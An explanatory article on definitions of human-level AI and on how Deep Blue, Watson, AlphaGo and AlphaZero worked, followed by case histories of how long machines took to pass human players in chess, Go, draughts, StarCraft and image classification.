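# Do current AI systems have the capabilities predicted for human-level AI?

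## What human-level AI means and what it is expected to do

Human-level artificial intelligence (AI) is AI that can do the full range of tasks people can do. By contrast, a narrow system, such as a chess program, performs well at one task or a small family of tasks but cannot do others. Many AI researchers have pursued human-level AI since the 1956 Dartmouth College conference that started the modern field, and some of the largest AI companies now name it as their mission. For years, the standard forecast was that human-level AI was several decades away and that machines might quickly surpass people after reaching it.

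That forecast combines three claims: that current systems lack some human abilities, that human-level AI is several decades away, and that superhuman AI may follow soon after human-level AI exists. Some of these claims could be true and others false, though people tend to accept or reject them together. If today's systems lack one important ability and a laboratory supplies it next year, the first claim is true and the second is false. A long wait for human-level AI also wouldn't show how quickly superhuman AI would follow, since human-level AI could take until 2080 and machines far better than anyone could appear in 2081. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) had a separate question on that last step. Respondents had to assume that machines could already do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their median estimates were a 10% chance that machines vastly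 better than people at all professions would exist within two years of that point, and a 60% chance within thirty.

### Four definitions

Human-level AI is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI). According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026), Mark Gubrud used the term in a 1997 paper, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, coined it again in 2001 for the title of a book by Ben Goertzel. The term has since gained so many meanings that *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt et al., 2026), a RAND report, treats AGI as a family of concepts with no single threshold.

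Four definitions recur in forecasts. AI Impacts, a research group, uses two of them in its surveys of AI researchers: high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labour. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, defines AGI in its charter, although its chief executive, Altman (2026), restated the mission without a definition in *Our principles*. The fourth and most detailed definition is from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a standing panel of AI experts and proven forecasters, and appears in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

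| Term | What machines must be able to do | Physical work | Cost limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI (AI Impacts) | Every task, without help, better than human workers | Included | Below the human cost |
| Full automation of labour (AI Impacts) | Every occupation, better than human workers | Included | Below the human cost |
| AGI (OpenAI's charter) | With high autonomy, "outperform humans at most economically valuable work" | Not specified | None |
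| AGI (LEAP, 2026) | In every primarily non-physical occupation, beat the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks | Excluded | Five times the human cost |

AI Impacts told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, and to ignore anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury. LEAP counts only commercially available systems and fixes the human standard at 2025 performance. Without a fixed date, the standard would rise as better tools made people more capable.

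A system that proves theorems but cannot repair a pipe is already partly real. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) includes among recent AI results a proof that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up in finite time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), whose evidence ends in 2025, lists basic housework by robots among the things AI could not yet do. A machine that only proved theorems would fail all four definitions, however good the theorems. A broader hypothetical system could also draft contracts, audit accounts, plan lessons and do all other desk work better than nine professionals in ten, at three times what a professional costs, and still be unable to repair a pipe.

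By LEAP's definition this machine is AGI, provided that somebody sells it. It is not HLMI, because it cannot do the task of repairing a pipe and because it costs three times as much as a human. Cutting the price to a tenth would remove only the second obstacle. It is not full automation of labour either, because plumbing is an occupation and the machine cannot do it. Whether it meets OpenAI's definition depends on how one reads "most" and on whether manual work counts. *Position: Levels of AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), suggests that manual work probably does not, since OpenAI closed its robotics research division in 2021.

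The choice of definition can move the date of human-level AI by decades because AI abilities are what Bengio and colleagues call "jagged", meaning that the same system excels at hard tests and fails at some basic tasks. If machines gained every ability at the same pace, a system would cross all the thresholds at about the same time.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that the researchers surveyed gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2047 but of full automation of labour only by 2116, although the two terms seem to mean the same thing. Katja Grace, the paper's lead author, originally meant "task" so broadly that a whole occupation counted as one complicated task, according to the post *High level machine intelligence and full automation of labor*. On that reading, HLMI includes full automation and cannot come before it. Sarma and colleagues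 describe full automation as requiring deployment in the economy as well as capability, which would explain some of the delay. The survey's wording does not support this, since it asked when such machines could be built, not when firms would use them. An older survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom used the name HLMI for a much lower standard, machines that can do most professions at least as well as a typical person.

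Deployment should be considered separately, though. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages: when a capable system first exists, probably inside the company that made it; when people use it widely; and when productivity or employment visibly changes. American factories began adopting electricity two to four decades before productivity rose across the sector. Software spreads much faster than electric motors did, so the lag may be shorter this time. Still, a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

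### Breadth and level of performance

Musser points out in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that generality and level of intelligence are separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but useless for anything else. The first large language models could attempt almost any task put into words, though they were barely articulate. Morris and colleagues had earlier based their scheme on the same distinction. Breadth, which they call generality, is the range of tasks on which a system reaches a given standard. Depth, or performance, is how well it does a task compared with adults who have the relevant skill. For example, a machine's written English is compared only with that of people fluent in English.

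| Level of performance | Standard | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | SHRDLU, a rule-based program of 1971 | ChatGPT, as rated in 2023 |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Watson, IBM's question-answering system | None |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile | DALL-E 2, an image generator | None |
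| Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue (chess), AlphaGo (Go) | None |
| Superhuman | Better than every person | Stockfish (chess), AlphaFold (protein structures) | None |

A general system's level is the standard it reaches on most tasks, so a few brilliant results do not raise it. In September 2023 Morris and colleagues judged chatbots competent at short essays and simple programming but only emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics, so they rated them "Emerging AGI" overall. The empty cells in the right-hand column also reflect their judgement at the time, not a test of the systems of December 2026. In this scheme, AGI must be able to learn new skills and recognise when to ask for help. It does not have to perform physical tasks, although these add to a system's breadth. The desk-work machine that cannot repair a pipe would therefore be an "Expert AGI" if it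 could also learn.

Morris and colleagues do not propose a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) for their scheme. They also do not specify what share of tasks a system must pass, though they guess that it will be very high and probably less than 100%. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel object that the scheme classifies systems only as "narrow" or "general", and they propose five degrees of generality instead. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reviews this dispute.

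Burnell and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, have since tried to fill the gap with ten mental faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning, learning and social cognition. They would test each faculty on tasks new to the system and compare its scores with those of a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar standard, the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Both standards are easier to meet than LEAP's, because a machine could reason better than the median adult and still be worse at accounting than professional accountants.

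The word "superhuman" can also refer to one task or to many. Stockfish is superhuman at one game. The superhuman AI that worries or excites forecasters would beat the best people at virtually all tasks, and is often called artificial superintelligence. Morris and colleagues define it as outperforming every individual human over a wide range of tasks. Genewein and colleagues set a far higher bar, requiring a system to reliably outdo tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. A forecast that superhuman AI will come "soon after" human-level AI is a good deal bolder under this second definition. Genewein and colleagues also expect the first human-level AI to already be superhuman at many tasks when it appears, because current models exceed people in many respects.

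### The predicted abilities

Behind the definitions lies a fairly stable set of expectations about what human-level AI would be able to do.

- It could do any intellectual job. An employer could take it on as a remote worker and hand over the whole position, including the planning and the dealings with other people.
- It could do original research. Sarma and colleagues describe systems that would carry a scientific project from the hypothesis through the design of experiments to their execution, at or above the level of a human expert. Proving a conjecture that somebody else has posed is one part of such work.
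- It could do physical work. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus proposed cooking competently in an arbitrary kitchen as a test. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, goes further and lists AI that could produce its own inputs, from chips to solar panels.
- It could learn new tasks as fast as people do. Morris and colleagues consider learning essential because developers cannot prepare a system in advance for every use. The AI researcher Joscha Bach, whom Musser interviewed, would add economy: a truly intelligent system should not have to read the entire internet first.
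- It could do AI research itself. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* contains the prediction that AI doing AI research will determine the pace of progress within the next few years. On this ability rests the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI at an ever faster rate.

These abilities may not arrive together. Todd thinks AI could automate AI research before it can do most other jobs. If so, the rapid improvement that people usually expect to follow human-level AI could begin before it. A system that could automate AI research but not plumbing, for example, would fall short of HLMI but could still set off that improvement. Skill at AI research therefore matters more than skill at plumbing for the claim about what follows human-level AI, but both matter for the claim that machines can replace all human labour.

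### How present systems are built

Most of the AI systems that people now compare with human beings begin as language models. A language model is a neural network, which consists of many simple processing units joined by connections of adjustable strength, called weights. During pre-training, developers feed the model vast amounts of text, often with images and sound, and train it to predict what comes next. After each mistake, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly. According to Bengio and colleagues, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and the algorithm strengthens whatever earned a reward. The reward may depend on people's preferences or, in mathematics and programming, on an automatic check that the answer is correct. Developers have also trained models to write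 out long chains of intermediate steps before answering, which has improved performance most clearly where a machine can check those steps. Developers turn a model into an agent, which pursues a goal over many steps with little supervision, by surrounding it with software called a harness or scaffolding. The harness supplies tools such as a web browser, a memory and control of a computer, and runs the model in a loop of planning, acting and reading the result. The same model can therefore look more or less able depending on its harness. Burnell and colleagues compare this to judging a person more intelligent for having a calculator.

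## How Deep Blue, Watson and AlphaGo worked, and what they could not do

Before language models, the best-known successes of AI were victories over human champions. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. IBM's Watson beat two champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, and in 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, who had won 18 international titles at the board game Go. All three were narrow systems, but some of the methods behind them also worked on problems other than the original games.

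### Deep Blue

Deep Blue looked ahead through possible moves and scored the positions it reached. *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (Hsu, 1999) traces this design to a scheme the mathematician Claude Shannon outlined in 1949. A program of this kind has a move generator, which lists the legal moves, and an evaluation function, which scores a position by estimating how far ahead the machine is, usually in pawns. A search procedure then works backward from the scores of future positions to score the present one.

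With unlimited computing power, the program could follow every line of play to the end of the game and count a win as +1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, without needing estimates. Chess has far too many lines for that, so the program stops after a certain number of moves and relies on the evaluation function's estimates.

The rule for carrying the numbers back is called minimax. On the machine's turn, a position is worth as much as the best position the machine can move to. On the opponent's turn, it is worth only as much as the position the opponent can move to that is worst for the machine, because a competent opponent will choose that one. Suppose the machine can play A, B or C, the opponent has three replies to each, and the program looks no further.

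| Machine's move | After reply 1 | After reply 2 | After reply 3 | Value of the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +2 | +1 | +4 | +1 |
| B | +6 | −5 | Not examined | −5 or lower |
| C | 0 | Not examined | Not examined | 0 or lower |

The opponent would answer A with reply 2, so A is worth +1. The first reply to B scores +6, the highest score the program finds, but the second scores −5. Since the opponent would choose the second over the first, B is worth at most −5, and the program can skip the third reply. The first reply to C scores 0, which is already below +1, so the program skips the other two. It plays A after scoring six positions instead of nine.

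Skipping branches in this way is called alpha-beta pruning, and it saves work without changing the result. Pruning saves nothing if the program examines moves in the worst order, but according to Hsu it lets the program search roughly twice as deep if it examines the best moves first. Deep Blue searched close to 40 billion positions for each move. If its move ordering had been ideal, a plain minimax search would have needed up to 40 billion times as many positions to search as deep.

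Stopping the search at a fixed depth creates another problem. If the last move searched is a queen taking a protected pawn, the material count puts the machine a pawn ahead, although it is about to lose the queen. Chess programs therefore keep searching captures past the limit until one side has none left or would do better not to capture. In an early measurement, this extra search helped as much as looking four moves deeper (two by each player). It multiplied the number of positions by only two to four, whereas four more moves of ordinary search could multiply it by a thousand.

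Deep Blue examined chess positions with 480 purpose-built chips. Each chip could examine 2 to 2.5 million positions a second, and the whole machine sustained about 200 million. In a search twelve moves deep, counting both players' moves, one of its 30 processors searched the first four moves, all 30 searched the next four, and the chips searched the last four along with the captures. In forcing lines, where a player has few sensible replies, the software extended the search to about 40 moves.

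Speed alone had not been enough. Kasparov and an earlier version of Deep Blue were tied after four games in 1996, but he then identified its weaknesses and won the last two. For the rematch, the team made chess knowledge its first priority and speed its second. Hsu put as many features of a position as he could into the chip and made their weights adjustable from software so that the team could correct odd behaviour during the match, and the team did change the weights between games. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), describing their own system, also credit a database of grandmaster games. Deep Blue won the 1997 match by 3½ points to 2½, with two wins, one loss and three draws.

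An incident from that match shows how easily observers can misread a machine. In the first game, Deep Blue made a sacrifice so illogical that Kasparov suspected human interference or something like creativity. *Thinking Machines*, a history of AI in the magazine Distillations, reports that the engineer Murray Campbell said years later that the program had failed to settle on a best move, so a safeguard had made it play one at random. The move still troubled Kasparov in the deciding game, in which he blundered.

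Almost everything that made Deep Blue strong was specific to chess. Its chips generated chess moves, and its evaluation function scored chess positions. Its search method, alpha-beta search, also worked in other games. Programmers combined it with new evaluation functions to reach superhuman play in checkers and Othello, and later to beat champions at shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. But people had to supply the knowledge of each new game. The approach failed in Go because nobody could write a good evaluation function.

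### Watson

IBM built Watson to play *Jeopardy!*, a less structured game than chess. Three contestants hear clues on almost any subject, often worded as puns or riddles, and compete to buzz in first. A wrong answer loses money. The team started with a question-answering program that four people at IBM had spent six years developing. It got 13% of 500 past clues right (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, *Building Watson*, 2010).

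Watson's developers first considered how far a database could answer the clues. In a sample of 20,000 clues, they found 2,500 different types of answer, such as "country" or "manoeuvre", and the 200 most common types covered less than half of the clues. Watson could look up the answer directly in a database for fewer than 2% of clues. For the rest, it had to use ordinary text such as encyclopaedias, dictionaries, news articles and literary works, which were stored in advance because the rules didn't allow access to the live web.

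The system went through the following steps for each clue.

1. It analysed the grammar of the clue, looked for a word that showed what type of answer to give, and split complicated clues into parts.
2. It ran many searches of its stored text and extracted several hundred candidate answers. The right answer was among the top 250 for about 85% of clues. If it was missing at this stage, Watson could not recover.
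3. Quick tests, such as whether a candidate was of the right type, reduced the list to about 100.
4. For each remaining candidate it searched again, this time with the candidate inserted into the clue, and more than 50 scoring programs rated the passages it found.
5. It merged different names for the same thing, such as "Abraham Lincoln" and "Honest Abe", and combined the scores into a ranking and a confidence for each answer.
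6. It compared its confidence in the best answer with the state of the game and decided whether to buzz.

Ferrucci and colleagues illustrate Watson's scoring with a clue about a man who received a presidential pardon on September 8, 1974. Watson retrieved a passage about Ford pardoning Nixon on that date. A program that counted shared words gave "Ford" and "Nixon" nearly the same score, because both names appear in the passage. Another program compared grammatical roles and gave Nixon a higher score, because the clue was about the man who received the pardon. Other programs checked dates and places. For a clue about a man who became a tax collector in Andalusia in 1594, the date ruled out Thoreau, who was born in 1817, but not Cervantes.

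None of these scorers was reliable alone. Watson learned how to weight them from past questions with known answers, using different weights for different kinds of question. The resulting confidence mattered as much as the answer. If a right answer wins $1,000 and a wrong one loses $1,000, answering gains money on average only when the contestant is more than 50% likely to be right. Ferrucci and colleagues compare two systems that can each answer 40% of the clues correctly. If one can identify perfectly which of its answers are right, it can attempt half of the clues and get 80% of those correct. The other cannot distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, so it would average 40% correct however few clues it attempted.

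Watson initially needed two hours per clue on a single processor, but only three to five seconds when spread over 2,500 processor cores. By 2010 it answered 70% of clues with about 85% precision, while winners of past games had typically answered 40–50% of clues with 85–95% precision. These figures are not quite comparable, since human winners could answer only when they beat their rivals to the buzzer. Watson won 64% of its practice games against former contestants, which included the buzzer.

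The match took place at IBM's research laboratory in January 2011 and aired a month later. Ferrucci (2013), who led the project, writes that Watson "soundly defeated" its two opponents. Watson finished with $77,147, against $24,000 for Ken Jennings, who had once won 74 games in a row, and $21,600 for Brad Rutter. IBM and the producers had agreed beforehand to leave out clues with pictures or sound and clues for which the host has to explain special rules, both of which human contestants normally face.

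More of Watson than of Deep Blue could in principle be reused for other tasks. Watson's underlying software, DeepQA, was a general system for proposing answers and weighing evidence. Ferrucci and colleagues tested it on questions from the Text Retrieval Conference, a research competition whose questions are simpler in form than quiz clues. In 2008 the unmodified system answered about 35% correctly, against more than 50% on *Jeopardy!* clues. After they spent a few weeks adding components for the new questions and retraining the ranking, it exceeded 60%. When they repeated the test in 2010, adaptation raised the result from 51% to 67%. These results were good evidence that engineers could adapt the design to another set of short factual questions.

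IBM wanted to use Watson for more than *Jeopardy!*. Ferrucci (2010) listed healthcare among the intended uses in a set of slides titled *Building Watson*, and the paper of the same title reported that adaptation to medicine had begun. The best-known project was a system to advise cancer doctors at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas. The hospital spent about $62 million on it and let it lapse in 2016, before it had entered regular clinical use. IBM sold most of its Watson Health business to an investment firm in 2022.

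Watson's design suggests one reason for its trouble in medicine. A *Jeopardy!* clue has a single right answer, and Watson learned its weights from thousands of solved clues in the show's archive. Treatment decisions seldom come with known right answers. Specialists disagree, the outcome may take years to appear, and the important facts are scattered through a patient's notes. The MD Anderson case cannot prove that the method was at fault, because hospital software can fail for many other reasons, including changes to the patient records it depends on. But winning at *Jeopardy!* gave little reason to expect success in a hospital.

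### AlphaGo

Deep Blue's approach was hard to apply to Go for two reasons. First, Go has roughly 10^360 possible sequences of moves, compared with 10^123 for chess. It has about 250 legal moves per position, compared with 35 in chess, and a game lasts about 150 moves, compared with 80. Second, Go positions are hard to evaluate. A chess program can begin by counting pieces, but Go has no comparably simple count.

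In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) replaced the hand-written evaluation with neural networks. A policy network took in the board as a grid, much as an image-recognition network takes in a picture, and gave each legal move a probability. They trained it on 30 million positions from games by strong human players on an online server, until it predicted the human move 57% of the time. They then had a copy of the network play against earlier versions of itself and adjusted it to make the moves that led to wins more probable. The improved copy beat the original in more than 80% of games.

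AlphaGo used a separate value network to estimate who would win from a given position. At first, training it on whole human games led it to memorise those games and do poorly on new ones, because successive positions in a game differ by only one stone but share the same result. Silver and colleagues solved this by generating 30 million positions, each from a different game the program played against itself.

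The networks guided Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations by simulating thousands of lines of play. At each step of a simulation, the program chooses the move with the highest Q + u. Q is the average result of earlier simulations through that move. The bonus u is proportional to P/(1 + N), where P is the policy network's probability for the move and N is the number of times the search has already tried it. For a move with P = 0.5, P/(1 + N) falls from 0.5 to 0.25 after one visit and to 0.05 after nine. The search therefore starts with moves that look natural to a strong player and later favours those that led to good results in earlier simulations.

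When a simulation reaches a new position, AlphaGo scores it in two ways. The value network estimates the outcome, and a much faster but cruder policy plays the game out to the end. AlphaGo averages the two scores and uses the average to update its ratings of the moves that led there. After the last simulation, it plays the move that the search visited most often. The search worked better with the network trained to imitate people than with the stronger copy trained by self-play. Silver and colleagues think this is because people consider a more varied set of good moves, while the stronger network concentrated on a single best one.

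AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs. In October 2015 it beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0, a result that experts had thought was at least a decade away. In that match it evaluated thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had against Kasparov, because it used neural networks to choose which moves to explore and to estimate how good each position was. A version with larger networks beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016.

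AlphaGo's trained networks worked only for Go. The human games, the board format and some hand-made patterns in the fast policy were also specific to Go. But the method of imitating experts, improving through self-play and searching with the resulting networks had much less knowledge of Go built into it than Deep Blue's chips had of chess. DeepMind used its next two programs to test how much of the remaining Go-specific material was necessary.

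### Learning without human games

AlphaGo Zero, which Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, started from random play instead of training on human games. A single network assigned probabilities to moves and evaluated positions. In each position of a self-play game, the network guided a tree search, which usually found better moves than the network had suggested. Training then adjusted the network to match the search results. The improved network made the next search stronger, and that search produced better moves for the network to learn from.

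In mathematical terms, training reduces the quantity

l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖².

Here z is the result of the game (+1 for a win, −1 for a loss), and v is the network's prediction of it. If the network predicted 0.2 and the player won, the first term is 0.8² = 0.64. The second term is small when the network's move probabilities p match the probabilities π from the search. The last term, scaled by c, penalises large weights θ to discourage the network from memorising its data.

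After three days of training, in which it played 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on human games. It predicted human experts' moves better than the self-taught program did, but the self-taught program beat it within a day of training. Human examples had helped AlphaGo get started, but its final strength did not come from them.

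AlphaGo Zero still had some knowledge of Go built in: the rules, a network shaped to fit a 19 × 19 board, and the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go position doesn't change its value. Chess lacks that symmetry because pawns move in only one direction. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the next program, AlphaZero, which therefore did not assume symmetry and also allowed for draws. AlphaZero used the same method for chess, shogi and Go, with nearly identical settings.

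| Game | Opponent | AlphaZero's result in 100 games | Self-play games in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish, a champion chess program | 28 wins, 72 draws, no losses | 44 million |
| Shogi | Elmo, a champion shogi program | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses | 24 million |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero after three days of training | 60 wins, 40 losses | 21 million |

AlphaZero examined 80,000 chess positions a second, while Stockfish examined 70 million. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after only four hours of training, but this took a great deal of computing, with 5,000 specialised processors generating games at the same time. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) credits AlphaZero as the first to show that a program can be "general *and* strong".

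AlphaZero's method worked for more than one game, but each trained program could play only one. Silver and colleagues trained a separate copy for each game, starting from random weights every time. The chess copy could not process a shogi position, because its input was an 8 × 8 board and shogi uses a 9 × 9 board. The sets of moves also differed, with 4,672 encoded moves for chess and 11,259 for shogi. A person who knows chess has a head start in shogi, but nothing AlphaZero learned about one game helped it with the other.

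The method also had requirements that board games meet. The program needs exact rules to simulate the consequences of a move. Both players see the whole board, every game ends with a clear result, and practice takes only computing time. DeepMind later applied the method to other problems that could be put in the same form. In 2022, its AlphaTensor program found faster ways to multiply matrices by treating the search as a game for one player. Few jobs can be put in this form. In cancer care, for example, no simulator can play out 44 million courses of treatment for a patient and reliably show which ones would work.

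### From one game to many tasks

Today's general models are trained more like AlphaGo than AlphaZero. AlphaGo first imitated human experts and then improved through reinforcement learning. Developers of language models likewise begin with pre-training on human text and then use reinforcement learning. In mathematics and programming, they score the model's answers with automatic checks, just as the rules of Go determined whether AlphaGo had won.

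The biggest change was in the training material. AlphaGo's first stage used only Go positions, whereas pre-training uses text on nearly every subject that people write about. To predict the next words of a chess commentary, a contract and a physics textbook, a model has to learn something about all three, and it stores what it learns in a single set of weights. Much of this knowledge can serve several purposes. For example, grammar and arithmetic are useful in both the contract and the textbook.

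This change also brought back human examples, only a few years after AlphaGo Zero had done without them. A program can use the rules of Go to generate unlimited practice games and score them without human help. Ordinary work has no such rules, so developers start with what people have already written. Silver and colleagues had warned that human data may limit a system to the level of the people who produced it. Reinforcement learning offers a way past that limit, but it is easiest to apply where a machine can check the result, which is one reason to expect a general model's abilities to be uneven.

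Language models can handle a much wider range of tasks than these earlier systems could. To move AlphaZero to another game, engineers had to encode the rules and moves and train a new network. Adapting Watson to another kind of factual question took weeks and required new components. The user of a language model can switch from a translation to a tax problem by typing a different request. Early general models had this range but performed less well, which is why Morris and colleagues rated the chatbots of 2023 several levels below Deep Blue and AlphaGo.

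Deep Blue's victory established that a machine could play chess at world-champion level under match conditions. It also showed that excellent chess does not require general intelligence, which lowers the value of chess as a test of general intelligence in machines. A person who can beat the world champion can almost certainly also read a rulebook, learn a new card game and find the way to the playing hall, because people learn chess with faculties that they use for everything else. Deep Blue had no such faculties, and an IBM engineer had to move its pieces.

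A win can still be evidence about other tasks if one knows how the machine achieved it. Deep Blue's success was a reason to expect progress in games for which people could write a good evaluation function. AlphaGo Zero's success extended that expectation to games for which nobody could write one, as long as the rules were exact and the program could play many practice games quickly. Neither result supported a prediction about cancer treatment or housework, which lack those conditions.

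With a general model, it is somewhat safer to infer from success at one task that it will succeed at another, because the same weights have to do both. But if a developer trained the model heavily for one contest, or built a harness around it for that contest, the result will overstate what the model can do elsewhere. Testing the same system on many dissimilar tasks, without rebuilding it for each one, measures generality much more directly than another victory in a field where it already excels.

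## How long machines took to pass human players

How soon superhuman AI might follow human-level AI depends partly on the gap between ordinary people and the best ones. A machine that improves steadily should cross a small gap quickly. AI Impacts tested this idea with case histories of several games, the classification of photographs and the diagnosis of diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease. For each task, it looked for the year machines matched a human beginner and the year they passed the best humans. In most cases, machines took decades to get from the first level to the second.

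### Chess

Chess has unusually good records because players have Elo ratings, which measure playing strength and are calculated from game results. A player whose rating is d points above the opponent's has an expected score per game of

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. A lead of 400 points gives an expected score of about 0.91, or 10 to 1. Beginners have ratings of about 800 and average players about 1500. The highest human rating on record in 2020 was Magnus Carlsen's 2882, from 2014.

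AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) places machines at beginner level in 1957, when a program played at a rating of about 800. In 2006, the program Rybka 1.2 reached 2902 on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list, passing the highest human rating at the time, Garry Kasparov's 2851. Machines therefore took about 49 years to go from beginner level to above the best human rating, gaining an average of 43 points a year.

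Chess programs kept improving without slowing down after they passed human players. The top program's rating rose by an average of 47 points a year from 2006 to July 2020, when it was 3558. Against that program, Carlsen at his peak would have an expected score of about 2%. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found a similarly steady rise in the Swedish ratings from 1984 to 2018. The most notable jump, in 2008, equaled only four years of earlier progress, and part of it came from faster test computers.

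Deep Blue may have been stronger than Kasparov when it beat him in 1997, but their six-game match was far too short to tell. Deep Blue won by a single point, and if two equally strong players draw half of their games, each has about a 39% chance of winning a match of that length. Many people nevertheless date superhuman chess to that match.

The ratings for early programs are much less reliable than the later ones. The figure of 800 for 1957 comes from a diagram in a book by the roboticist Hans Moravec, and AI Impacts could not find Moravec's source. Another unsourced diagram shows a machine above 1000 in about 1950, several years before the program usually called the first complete one. The Swedish ratings come from programs playing one another, so they are only roughly comparable with human ratings. At 47 points a year, an error of 100 points would move the 2006 date by about two years.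 None of these errors is large enough to reduce the crossing time from several decades to a few years.

### Go and other tasks

| Task | Beginner level | Top human level | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | About 49 |
| Go | Before 1987 | 2017 | More than 30 |
| English draughts (checkers) | About 1956 | 1994 | About 38 |
| StarCraft | 1998 | 2018 (strong professional) | About 21 |
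| Image classification | 2012 (untrained person) | 2015 (trained person) | 3 |

The first Go program dates from 1968. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) concludes that programs were better than human beginners by 1987. This date is based on informed guesses from a Go programmer and a Go wiki, because early programs seldom entered human tournaments and so had no ratings.

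Grace's end date takes some inference. In May 2017, AlphaGo won a three-game match against Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player. That October, DeepMind reported that AlphaGo Zero had beaten the May version in 89 games out of 100, a lead of about 360 Elo points. AlphaGo Zero was therefore stronger than Ke Jie unless the May version was more than 360 points weaker than him. A program 360 points weaker would win about 11% of its games against him and have roughly a 3% chance of winning a three-game match.

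The evidence for draughts is weaker, both for when programs reached beginner level and for when they passed the best human players. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts*, the case for beginner level in 1956 rests partly on a demonstration that impressed IBM's shareholders enough to raise the share price. In 1994 the program Chinook became world champion when Marion Tinsley withdrew because of cancer after six draws. Chinook was about as good as the best human player, but it had not won a game in the match. In 2007 researchers proved that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, so the best possible result against a perfect opponent is known for draughts, but not for chess.

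StarCraft is a video game in which players build bases and armies in real time and cannot see everything the opponent does. In *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, Korzekwa (2020) says that AI reached beginner level when the game was released in 1998, citing people who write StarCraft programs. He ends the crossing in December 2018, when DeepMind's AlphaStar beat the professional player MaNa 5–0 at the sequel, StarCraft II, rather than at the original game.

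It is also unclear how much of AlphaStar's success came from better decisions, since it may have had advantages in speed and view. *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (Korzekwa, 2019) found that AlphaStar needed peaks of almost 500 precise actions a minute in combat in every game it won, while professionals typically peaked at 200 to 350. In one game AlphaStar averaged only 180 actions a minute to MaNa's 270, but MaNa's fastest bursts were mostly harmless switching between units early in the game. AlphaStar could also see the whole map at once. A version that had to move its view around as people do lost to MaNa in January 2019, though it had only half as much training. DeepMind later limited both speed and view, and that version still outperformed 99.8% of players, according to Gamepressure's *AI Among Top StarCraft 2 Players*.

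Image classification had by far the shortest crossing of the five. In the annual contest for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, programs made five guesses at the category of each image. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) set beginner level at an error rate of 19%, the median for five people who were asked to try the task. The best program of 2010 had an error rate of 28.2%. AlexNet, a neural network, reached 15.3% in 2012, and another network reached 4.5% in 2015, slightly better than the 5.1% of a person who had practised on a few hundred images.

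However, the top human performer on ImageNet was a researcher who had practised briefly, whereas a world chess champion has practised for decades. Nobody sorts photographs into ImageNet's categories for a living, and machines might have taken longer to pass someone with a champion's experience. Success on ImageNet also did not mean that machines saw as well as people. AIhub's *Image recognition accuracy* (2024) noted that people still outperformed object-recognition models in real-world use nine years later.

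Machines also passed human players quickly at Atari video games. Brundage found in *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (2016) that programs were near human performance only briefly, around 2014 and 2015. By March 2016, the programs' average score across games was about six times the human score.

### How wide the human range is

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued that machines should cross the range of human ability quickly, an argument the blogger Scott Alexander explains in Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*. Mice and chimpanzees are separated by a great deal of evolution and differ enormously in their number of neurons, while all human brains are much alike. The gap between an average person and Einstein should therefore be much smaller than the gap between a mouse and a chimpanzee, though people tend to picture the two as about the same size. If the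 human range is that narrow, an AI that took ten years to go from mouse to chimpanzee might go from average person to Einstein in a day.

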